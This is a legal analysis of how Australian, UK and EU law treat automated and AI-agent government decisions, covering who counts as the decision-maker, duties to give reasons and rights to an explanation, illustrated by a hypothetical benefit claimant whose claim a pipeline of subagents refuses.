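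The office later told Mr Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. He argued that it could not make the 2016 decision because it had already used up its power to waive interest by issuing the letter.

Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington JJ, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum settled the whole debt. But they dismissed his appeal because a decision to waive interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. There had been an outward act but no such mental process. Mr Celantano had not decided anything about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much, and nobody else had considered it.

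The majority took this test from *Semunigus* (1999), which concerned whether a refugee tribunal had finished deciding a case when a late submission arrived. They accepted that the result might seem unfair and that people might be less able to rely on official letters, but they thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

Kerr J dissented. He accepted that decisions generally involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since some agencies already used computers to decide in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Mr Celantano had the authority and the request before him, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr J compared him to an official who dictates a letter, then signs the copy without checking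 it and misses a mistake. Nobody could safely rely on such letters if officials could disown them because they had privately thought something different.

### How far the ruling reaches

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. This left the majority's test in place, although such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, regards the refusal as a missed opportunity. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office considered the test consistent with earlier authority.

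The tax office's own account casts doubt on the majority's view that the problem would be rare. *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, in Accountants Daily, reports that the system did not let the officer customise the text or the interest calculation. If so, the same mismatch could recur whenever an officer used that template for a case it did not fit.

Most of the later criticism concerns judicial review. Australia's judicial review statute, the ADJR Act, lets a person challenge a "decision". Ng et al. (2020) argue that if a decision requires human deliberation, a fully automated result probably falls outside the Act, which gives agencies a "perverse incentive" to remove people from the process. Anyone affected by such a result would also lose the right to request reasons under section 13.

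That conclusion goes further than the judgment does. The majority treated their test as a general description that might not suit every issue, and found the cases on reviewability under the ADJR Act of little help. They also distinguished a case about two organisations wanting to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council granted one application and so implicitly refused the other, without anyone having to think about the refusal. The refusal was a "decision" under a review statute, and the majority saw no inconsistency with their own ruling. A later court could therefore let someone challenge an automated refusal without departing from *Pintarich*.

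Even so, Huggins considers that the majority set a broader precedent, and cites *Grass v Slattery* (2018) as an example of its wider effect. Ng et al. identify another possible route, the High Court's constitutional power to review the conduct of federal officers. If an officer deducts money from a pension because a computer calculated a debt, a court can still examine what the officer did.

### What each opinion would imply for Ms Novak

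Suppose the authority drops the last step of its pipeline, so that Ms Novak's refusal is sent under an official's printed name but no official has read it. No court has ruled on such a case, so what follows is inference from the two opinions.

On the majority's test, nobody has refused Ms Novak's claim. It is still pending, and she could ask a court to order the authority to decide it. That would help her a little, though it would not get her the payment. But the same test would hurt a claimant whose application the pipeline had granted, because the authority could disown the grant as the tax office disowned its letter. The majority also expected evidence from anyone who said that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. In *Pintarich*, that evidence came from Mr Celantano, the tax office's own witness. Ms Novak would probably need the log to show that nobody had opened the draft.

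On Kerr J's approach, the letter would probably be a decision if an official was in charge of her claim and started the pipeline. The authority could not disown it, and she could challenge it. If the pipeline had picked up the claim by itself overnight, it is less clear how the dissent would apply. Kerr J wrote that an entire decision can now occur without human thought, but he also relied on Mr Celantano's authority, and said that people could safely disregard a tax demand from a dog catcher. A decision in his sense would not necessarily be lawful, because he included "purported" decisions, which have practical effects until a court sets them aside.

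Neither test would protect her from false reasons. If an official refused the claim because of condition B and then sent a letter about condition A without reading it, even the majority would find that a decision had been made.

### Officials who decide in a minister's name

The law has never required every office-holder to decide every case personally. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a food factory objected that a civil servant had considered whether to requisition it, instead of the Commissioners, who held the wartime power to do so. The English Court of Appeal rejected this objection. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

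In delegation, by contrast, the office-holder uses a statutory power to pass the function to someone else, who then normally decides in their own right. English councils, for example, can delegate most functions to a committee, a sub-committee or an officer under the Local Government Act 1972. *Pintarich* involved both arrangements, because the Commissioner delegated a power to the Deputy Commissioner, and Mr Celantano exercised it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

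Some powers are too serious for a minister to leave to others under *Carltona*. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. The legislation required the Secretary of State to consider each detention personally, but only a junior minister had considered Adams's.

Under *Carltona*, an official's decision also counts as the minister's, but the minister is not taken to know everything officials know. In a 2005 case about a minister's ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that the minister was not taken in law to know what only the department's officials knew. By analogy, an official who signs Ms Novak's refusal would not be taken to know about a letter from her physiotherapist that a subagent read and left out of its summary. Whether the official had a duty to look for the letter is a separate question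 about what the official must consider before signing.

An authority might argue that a subagent is simply another member of the department. The need is similar, since no minister can read a million claims. But Lord Greene's reasoning also depended on the minister being able to choose officials for their seniority and experience, and being accountable for them. A minister could be accountable for a pipeline too, but a court would be taking a considerable step if it treated software as an official without legislation.

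### Statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's

Several parliaments have legislated on this question. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets either an officer or a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make the Secretary of State's decisions on many benefits. If a provision like this covered Ms Novak's benefit, the authority could attribute the refusal to the Secretary of State even though no official had considered it.

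Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the minister's control. The law then deems the minister to have made those decisions, which means it treats this as true whether or not it is. By 2017, according to a news investigation cited by Huggins, 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies authorised computers to decide for the responsible officer. Nobody in *Pintarich* relied on such a provision. Where one applies, the majority's test should matter much less, because Parliament has already specified who counts as the decision-maker.

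The wording of these provisions varies, and the differences could matter for a pipeline. Ng et al. note that the provisions typically require an individual to have control of the system. The exception they give is section 66(2) of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which doesn't mention an individual and under which a program's decision is "taken to be a decision made by ASIC", the companies regulator. "Control" is easy to satisfy when a department writes the rules that its program applies. What it requires is less clear when an orchestrator itself decides how to divide up a claim, using a model that a private company trained and can alter.

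Deeming provisions can also reach further than their drafters may have expected. An Australian parliamentary committee worried that section 495A could let a program apply a discretionary "public interest" test for bridging visas. The minister replied that computer programs did not exercise the minister's personal powers, but this was an assurance about practice, which another minister could change.

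Austria is now debating similar questions. The campaign group epicenter.works opposes a draft law that, according to its *No human required*, would let authorities issue binding decisions without human review. The group objects in particular that the draft treats generative AI like the rule-based software of earlier laws. This matters for giving reasons as well as for accuracy, because a language model contains no coded rule that would explain a refusal.

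### Committees and other bodies with several members

A committee is a more natural comparison for three voting subagents, because the law already treats a committee's vote as one decision. But the law does this only for a body that legislation or another legal authority has created, with rules about who belongs to it and how it votes.

A committee can even give reasons that none of its members wrote. As noted earlier, a planning committee that follows its officer's report is inferred to have adopted the report's reasoning, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

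A decision-maker who adopts a report also adopts its faults. In *Mansell* (2017), the Court of Appeal explained that judges should read these reports fairly and without looking for minor mistakes, but should intervene if a report significantly misled the members on an important matter. If an official adopted a pipeline's draft that misreported how far Ms Novak could walk, the official would have adopted that error too.

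EU law is stricter about timing. In 1994 the Court of Justice annulled a European Commission decision against a cartel of plastics producers. The Court held that the commissioners, who decide as a group, had to adopt the statement of reasons together with the operative part, because the two form an indivisible whole. After that, staff could correct only spelling and grammar. Civil servants could draft the reasons, as they usually do, but only before the vote.

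If that rule applied by analogy, Ms Novak's pipeline would have difficulty meeting it, because the assessing subagents never see the letter that follows their vote. Even if they voted on a finished draft, they would only resemble a committee, since no legislation has given them a power to exercise. A majority might also still agree on the refusal without agreeing on a ground for it. It would be safer for the authority to follow the planning cases and have the pipeline write a report, which an official with the power to decide then adopts.

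### How well the comparison with people holds up

Comparing subagents to civil servants is useful for working out who should be responsible for a decision, but less useful for establishing what the reasons for it were. A minister cannot escape blame for a bad decision by naming the junior official who made it, and an authority should not be able to escape blame by naming a subagent.

Pasquale altogether rejects the argument that an AI system is just a stand-in for the clerk who writes memos for a decision-maker. He replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text. But how a model produces its output does not settle whether that output contains a sound analysis of Ms Novak's medical letters. Three institutional differences between clerks and AI systems are stronger grounds for the objection.

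A subagent holds no office. Nobody appoints it, and it owes no duties that a superior could enforce by disciplining or dismissing it. An office also limits what its holder may do, so a court can find that an officer exceeded their authority. A subagent's limits come from its prompt and permitted tools, and an orchestrator may write a new prompt for each claim.

A court also cannot question a subagent as a witness. *Pintarich* depended on Mr Celantano's evidence about what he had and had not considered, and the judges could test his account against his note of the call and his later emails. A subagent could not give such evidence because it keeps no memory of its run.

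The authority may also have replaced the model. This can lose more than a change of personnel, which offices are meant to survive. A civil servant who moves to another department still remembers the case and can give evidence. When a supplier withdraws a model version, the authority may not even be able to repeat the run, and a newer version might weigh Ms Novak's doctor against her physiotherapist quite differently.

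A similar problem arose with much older technology in *Re Schouten* (2011), an Australian tribunal case described by Ng et al. The department's representative could not explain how a computer had set a student's rate of youth allowance. The database and its programming had become so complex that the department could no longer replicate the calculation. The rate turned out to be correct, but the tribunal member warned that people cannot challenge a decision they do not understand, and called for explanations in plain English.

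### Why a statute cannot supply the reasons

*Re Schouten* also shows that a decision can lack an explanation even when we know who is responsible for it. The department was clearly answerable for the student's allowance, but it had no account of how it had arrived at the figure.

Legislation can settle who made a decision, because attribution is a legal status that Parliament can confer. But whether the decision had grounds, and what they were, are questions of fact. Parliament could abolish the duty to give reasons for decisions about Ms Novak's benefit, or could deem the drafting subagent's letter to be the minister's statement of reasons. Neither change would create a finding about her walking if no person or agent had made one.

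A deeming provision does not guarantee that the system exercised the power properly. *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (Huggins, 2025) describes an Australian system that cancelled the income support of 964 jobseekers. The law required someone to exercise a discretion before each cancellation, but the system skipped that step. Even if the cancellations had been attributed to a senior official, nobody would have considered whether to spare a particular jobseeker, so there would have been no reasons on that point to disclose.

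Melissa Perry, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, goes further and doubts that a machine can supply the reasons at all. In *Lessons from Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a speech to other judges, Perry (2025) reads a statutory duty to give reasons as a duty to disclose the decision-maker's own thinking, "warts and all", so that a court can look for errors in it. If AI wrote part of the reasons, she says, the search for error would become "an artificial one", perhaps even if the decision-maker testified to having adopted them. She also thinks that a machine's exercise of a discretion that Parliament gave to a federal officer would probably be invalid.

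A Canadian court gave much less weight to what the official was thinking. In *Mehrara* (2024), described in Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, immigration applicants wanted the court to examine working notes that an officer had generated with software called Chinook. Battista J refused because such notes are evidence of an officer's thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to assessing the reasons. He could decide the case from the applicants' evidence and the reasons they had received.

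Perry's concern is the more serious one in a system like Australia's, where *Wingfoot* required a medical panel to set out its actual path of reasoning. But her argument about artificiality is strongest where a person decides and a machine then invents the explanation. Under a deeming provision that validly covers the decision, there may be no human thinking to disclose. The nearest equivalent would be any findings that the assessing subagents recorded before they voted, which an official could truthfully state on the minister's behalf. If the subagents had recorded only their three votes to refuse, the official would know whose decision it was in law but would have to invent the reasons for it.

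## What have EU courts and laws required of automated decisions?

In the EU, Ms Novak could have two separate entitlements after a refusal. Administrative law may oblige the authority to give her reasons, and data protection law may let her demand an explanation of how a machine used her data. The best-known rulings on automated decisions concern the second entitlement and come from disputes involving private companies. Data protection law also binds public authorities, so the rulings are easy to apply to them. It is much harder to extend the rulings from a single scoring model to a pipeline of agents, and none of those discussed below addresses such a pipeline.

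### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only in these cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
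- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A benefits authority would normally need a law that authorises an automated decision, because benefits are not paid under a contract and a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data such as Ms Novak's medical letters. Article 22(4) allows a solely automated decision to be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in either case. A statute that merely named a computer as the decision-maker would therefore not allow an EU authority to refuse her without human involvement.

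Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access to one's own data, lets a person ask the controller (the body that decides why and how to process the data) whether it makes automated decisions of this kind. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide similar information without being asked when it obtains the data.

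### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked what the information was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

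The Court of Justice rejected this last argument in *SCHUFA*, published as the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). It held that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it in this way.

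The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

The score qualified as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score might not qualify if lenders gave it little weight. That makes the ruling hard to apply in advance, but a public authority can at least count how often its officials depart from a system's recommendations.

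### Which outputs of a pipeline could be decisions?

No court has applied *SCHUFA* to a pipeline, so the rest of this analysis is inference. The draft refusal is the easiest output to classify. If officials sign nearly all of the pipeline's drafts, the draft resembles OQ's score, and the authority could not avoid Article 22 by pointing to the signature. A letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) contains the same interpretation of the judgment, under which a decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated probability is automated even if a human takes the final decision.

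Outputs from earlier in the pipeline are harder cases. A statistical forecast on condition B would be the closest to a credit score. If one subagent calculates a 70% chance that Ms Novak will recover within 12 months, and the assessing subagents nearly always vote to refuse when the figure is that high, the forecast largely determines the result. A medical summary that leaves out her physiotherapist's letter could determine it just as much, although a summary is less obviously an evaluation of her than a forecast is.

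There is a good argument against extending the ruling this far. The case involved three separate parties, and the Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection that arose because the agency and the bank each had only part of the information. Ms Novak's authority runs every subagent and can keep all their outputs. If no official takes part, her refusal is already a solely automated decision, so there is no gap to fill. Treating every subagent's output as a further decision would give her half a dozen decisions to challenge but very little extra protection. Buying the model from a supplier would not necessarily change this. If the supplier processed her data only on the authority's instructions, the authority would remain the controller, whereas SCHUFA itself chose how to score people.

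The ruling matters more when an official does take part. They might think hard about the draft letter without knowing that a subagent had dropped the physiotherapist's evidence. The result would still follow from an automated step that the official never saw. The ruling is probably best read as requiring an explanation that goes back to the automated output that the result almost always follows. This reading would keep the purpose of *SCHUFA* without treating every handoff as a legal decision.

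### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found in a final decision that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice.

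According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data were used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. According to the headnotes in Data Protection Hub, a full description of every step is not sufficient either. In the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court also required the information to be "easily accessible".

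The Court settled an old dispute by finding a right to an explanation in Article 15 of the GDPR. Some scholars had argued that the regulation contained no such right because the words "explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble.

It also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A controller that considers some of the information secret must give that information to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved. So Ms Novak's authority could not simply reply that its contract with the model's supplier forbids disclosure. The problem would be harder if the supplier had never given the authority the information, because the authority would have nothing to submit.

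### Would a full pipeline log be enough?

Suppose Ms Novak asks for an explanation and the authority sends her the entire log, which runs to thousands of pages. *Dun & Bradstreet* implies that this would not be an adequate explanation, because the log describes every step and she could not reasonably be expected to find the few that mattered.

The authority may still need the log to write a proper explanation. The Court asked for the procedure actually applied, and a subagent that had not seen the log could write a short, clear summary of a procedure that the pipeline never followed. A better explanation would use selected details from the log. It might tell Ms Novak that the limit is 50 metres, that her doctor's letter gave 80 and her physiotherapist's gave 30, and that two assessing subagents cited the doctor's figure and one the physiotherapist's.

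The Court's suggestion about different data is easy to follow for a scoring formula, because the controller can change one number and recalculate. A pipeline's runs can differ, so the authority would have to change the doctor's figure, run the claim several times and report how often the pipeline granted it. This takes little effort and would help Ms Novak understand how the pipeline behaves, but it would not show why the original assessors preferred one letter to the other.

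The Dutch data protection authority went into more detail in a draft published for consultation in April 2026. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the 31-page document, which covers the right to an explanation and was open for comment until 26 May. The final version could differ.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the guidelines distinguish a general explanation from a specific one. The organisation volunteers the general explanation, usually before it decides, describing the process and the kinds of data involved. It provides the specific explanation on request, covering the personal data that counted in the individual decision, how the data relate to the outcome, and the essential elements of the algorithm, including the weight of each factor and intermediate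 steps such as scores.

For a pipeline, the intermediate steps would presumably include the subagents' findings and votes. The weights would be harder to report, because a language model has no fixed weight for a doctor's letter that the authority could look up. The regulator accepts that an organisation may have to supplement such techniques with other information.

The draft recommends layered explanations to reconcile its request for intermediate steps with the Court's view that a description of every step is not enough. The person first receives a short overview of the decision, her rights and the most relevant data, and can then click through to more detail. The regulator also advises against words like "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. If an authority wrote "We may have considered your medical letters", Ms Novak would not know whether it had, although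 the authority could check this in a decent log.

The regulator also applies *Dun & Bradstreet* to public bodies. In a 2025 annex about the tax authority, published in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen (official publications), it cited the ruling and wrote that automated decisions must always be recognisable, transparent and explainable to the person affected.

### Rulings on public authorities' own systems

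Other courts have dealt directly with systems that public authorities use. They usually asked whether the authority could use such a system at all, given what people and judges could learn about it, rather than whether a particular letter gave adequate reasons.

Systems that change their own rules have had the least favourable treatment. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice examined a directive under which EU countries screen air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that, because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. The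 holding on pre-determined criteria depends on the wording of one directive, but the point about remedies applies more widely because the right to an effective remedy comes from the EU Charter.

The French Constitutional Council had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when it reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. It upheld the law but required the controller to understand and control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had been applied to them. An authority therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval. The law also ruled out solely algorithmic decisions based on sensitive data, so a French authority could not have used an algorithm alone to refuse someone in Ms Novak's position based on her medical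 letters.

Neither ruling clearly covers a pipeline. A language model does not normally learn from the claims it processes, so in that narrow sense it is not self-learning. But an orchestrator that writes new instructions for each claim could direct the assessing subagents to ignore Ms Novak's pain when she walks, which would change the test for condition A without any official's approval. A supplier could also replace the model with a newer version. The French requirement to keep command of an algorithm and its changes fits both situations better than a ban on self-learning does. The authority could largely meet it by fixing the model version and the wording of the two conditions, and approving any change to either.

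The Dutch system SyRI linked data from several public bodies to identify people who might deserve investigation for fraud. In the *SyRI* case (2020), the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check the government's description of how the system worked.

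A flag from SyRI could lead to an investigation but was not itself a refusal. The court still found that the flag significantly affected private life, and did not need to decide whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR. A subagent that marked Ms Novak's file as suspicious could raise the same concern, even if the letter never mentioned fraud.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, came closest to connecting automation with the duty to give reasons. The education ministry had used software to assign teachers to schools, and some were posted far from home despite their stated preferences. In April 2019 the court held that the algorithm was legally an administrative rule, which people and judges must be able to know in full, including who wrote it, how it decides, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. The ministry had to accompany the technical formula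 with an explanation of the legal rule behind it. It was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts, and the court considered this defect serious enough to invalidate the procedure.

In December 2019 the same court added that the process must include a person who can check, confirm or reject the automated result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that the software company could not rely on confidentiality to avoid transparency, because a company accepts transparency when it supplies tools for public decisions.

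The Italian courts assumed that there is a rule to translate, as there is in software that ranks teachers. A language model that gives more weight to one medical letter than another follows no rule that a programmer could write out. An authority would be in a stronger position if it wrote the rule itself, for example that the more recent clinical measurement prevails, and used the subagents only to make findings under it.

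### Germany's limits on automated decisions

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's general administrative procedure code has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This limits full automation to cases where the law allows only one outcome on the facts.

The separate code for social benefits has a looser rule. Section 31a of its tenth book allows an authority to automate a decision completely if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant information from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. Two conflicting medical letters about how far Ms Novak can walk seem to be a very good reason to involve an official.

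Section 39 of the general code also lets an authority omit reasons when it issues a decision with the help of automatic equipment and the circumstances of the case do not call for them. The social code has a similar exception, but claimants can demand written reasons within a year. The exception made sense for routine notices that a computer printed in bulk, where the calculation was obvious from the notice. It makes much less sense for a pipeline, which can automate a disputed assessment. A German court would probably find that a refusal like Ms Novak's calls for reasons. Even if it did not, she could request an explanation under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

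### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's explanation is tied to solely automated decisions, which leaves out many people whose cases an official decided with the help of AI. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers some of them. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the text. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The following conditions apply:

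- The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it would very likely cover Ms Novak's pipeline. The Act exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. Assessing someone's health from her personal data is profiling, so an authority could not rely on the exemption by arguing that a subagent only does preparatory work. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It would matter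 to Ms Novak mainly if an official had really considered her case, because the GDPR's right to an explanation would then be unavailable.

It is less clear when she could use it. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did so partly because technical standards were missing, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III.

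Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment neither changed nor postponed it. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives the same date for Article 86, but it predates the amendment.

On a literal reading, the right in Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that Annex III is already a published list, and that the legislature would have postponed Article 86 if it had meant to. An authority could respond that a right cannot apply to a legal category that is not yet in effect.

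The transitional rules help the authority. For high-risk systems already in service before the new date, the Act will apply to operators only if the design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If this rule covers Article 86, an authority that introduced its pipeline in 2026 and did not change the design might not owe Ms Novak an explanation under the Act for several years. She would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone until a court decides whether the rule covers it.

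The rest of the Digital Omnibus package was not yet law in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It includes a proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to make the exception for contracts easier to use. The proposal would keep the exception for decisions that legislation authorises, so it would probably change little for a benefits authority.

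### How an explanation differs from reasons

The rights to an explanation and the duty to give reasons can all apply to the same refusal, but they depend on different facts.

| | Duty to give reasons | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owes it?** | A public authority | Any controller, public or private | Any deployer of a listed high-risk system, public or private |
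| **Does it matter how far a machine decided?** | Generally no, although German law allows some exceptions for automated decisions | Yes. It is tied to solely automated decisions, including scores on which a later decision strongly depends | Partly. The decision must be based on an AI system's output, but a person may have taken it |
| **What must the person learn?** | The facts and legal grounds that justify the result | Which data the controller used, and the procedure and principles it actually applied | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
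| **When?** | Normally with the decision | General information in advance, and an explanation on request | On request |
| **What if it is missing?** | A court may annul the decision | A regulator or court can order disclosure, and the regulator can impose a fine | Article 86 does not specify any effect on the decision |

The GDPR can apply where there is no administrative duty to give reasons. Dun & Bradstreet, a private company, had no such duty but still owed an explanation to the woman it had assessed. *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without sufficiently informing the drivers.

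An authority may owe reasons even when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. If an official reads Ms Novak's whole file and decides without AI, the authority may owe her reasons, but it has no automated logic to explain. The decision may also involve no personal data. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State considered permits that depended on AERIUS, software for calculating nitrogen pollution in nature reserves. It held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software, fully and without waiting for a request, because people could not otherwise challenge the decisions based on it. The court based this duty on what a fair challenge to a public decision requires, not on a right to personal data.

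Where both duties apply, satisfying one does not necessarily satisfy the other. The authority could tell Ms Novak which letters the subagents read and how a different walking distance would have changed their votes, yet never mention that the legislation sets a limit of 50 metres. That might explain the processing well, but it would be a poor statement of reasons. Or it could write that she can walk 80 metres and so fails condition A. That may be an adequate reason, but it would not reveal that the figure came from an automated summary that omitted her physiotherapist's letter, so she would know what to dispute but not where the mistake came from. An explanation may also arrive too late to help her challenge the refusal, because a controller normally has a month to answer a request for access and the deadline for a challenge can be just as short.

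## What have UK courts and laws required of automated decisions?

The UK kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten the part about automated decisions. UK courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* but need not follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both cases after the UK left. The UK also has no equivalent of Article 86 of the AI Act. This gap matters most to people whose cases an official decides with the help of AI, as now happens with asylum claims.

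### Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that the new rules are not retroactive.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. As in the EU, the rules apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit.

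When such a decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the controller to have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it.

Much of the relaxation would not help the authority in Ms Novak's case, because her medical letters are sensitive data, and Article 22B keeps conditions for such data that are much like the EU's. If the authority relied on her explicit consent, that consent would have to cover all the personal data used in the decision. An authority that assessed claims using only income and rent data would have more freedom.

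Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on when human involvement in a decision does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could perhaps use this power to classify an official's quick approval of a draft as meaningful involvement. Like the statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's, such a regulation would change the decision's legal category but not what the official had read or thought.

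### Where the regulator's guidance stands

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026, and the ICO's consultation (2026) closed on 29 May. In August, the law firm Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer, in its advisory *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), but the regulator's own timetable, in ICO's *Technology*, now gives "Winter 2026". On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions in September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

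The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect until 2027. The regulator is also still gathering views on agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator's questions covered logging and who counts as the controller. The regulator's position on pipelines could therefore change, and the guidance described below is a draft.

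### What the draft would require of a pipeline

The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision in automated decision-making (ADM) broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence action or engage someone's rights. Under this definition, a system that only applies a rule that a person has set, such as rejecting a certain type of payment card, does not make a decision.

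The draft does not discuss a pipeline like Ms Novak's, but its definition is fairly easy to apply to the program that checks her address against a residence rule, which makes no decision of its own, and to the three assessing subagents, which clearly evaluate her. The medical summary is as hard to classify as it was under *SCHUFA*, because it influences the votes but may not contain any conclusion about her entitlement.

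The draft is stricter about human involvement than the wording of Article 22A. The person involved should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's limitations and take into account the data on which the decision was based. They should do this for every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. An official who read only Ms Novak's draft letter would probably not meet this standard, because they would not have considered the data behind the decision.

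Organisations can easily misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Arnold & Porter report that the regulator's research on recruitment found that many employers were probably making such decisions, and that several did not realise or acknowledge it.

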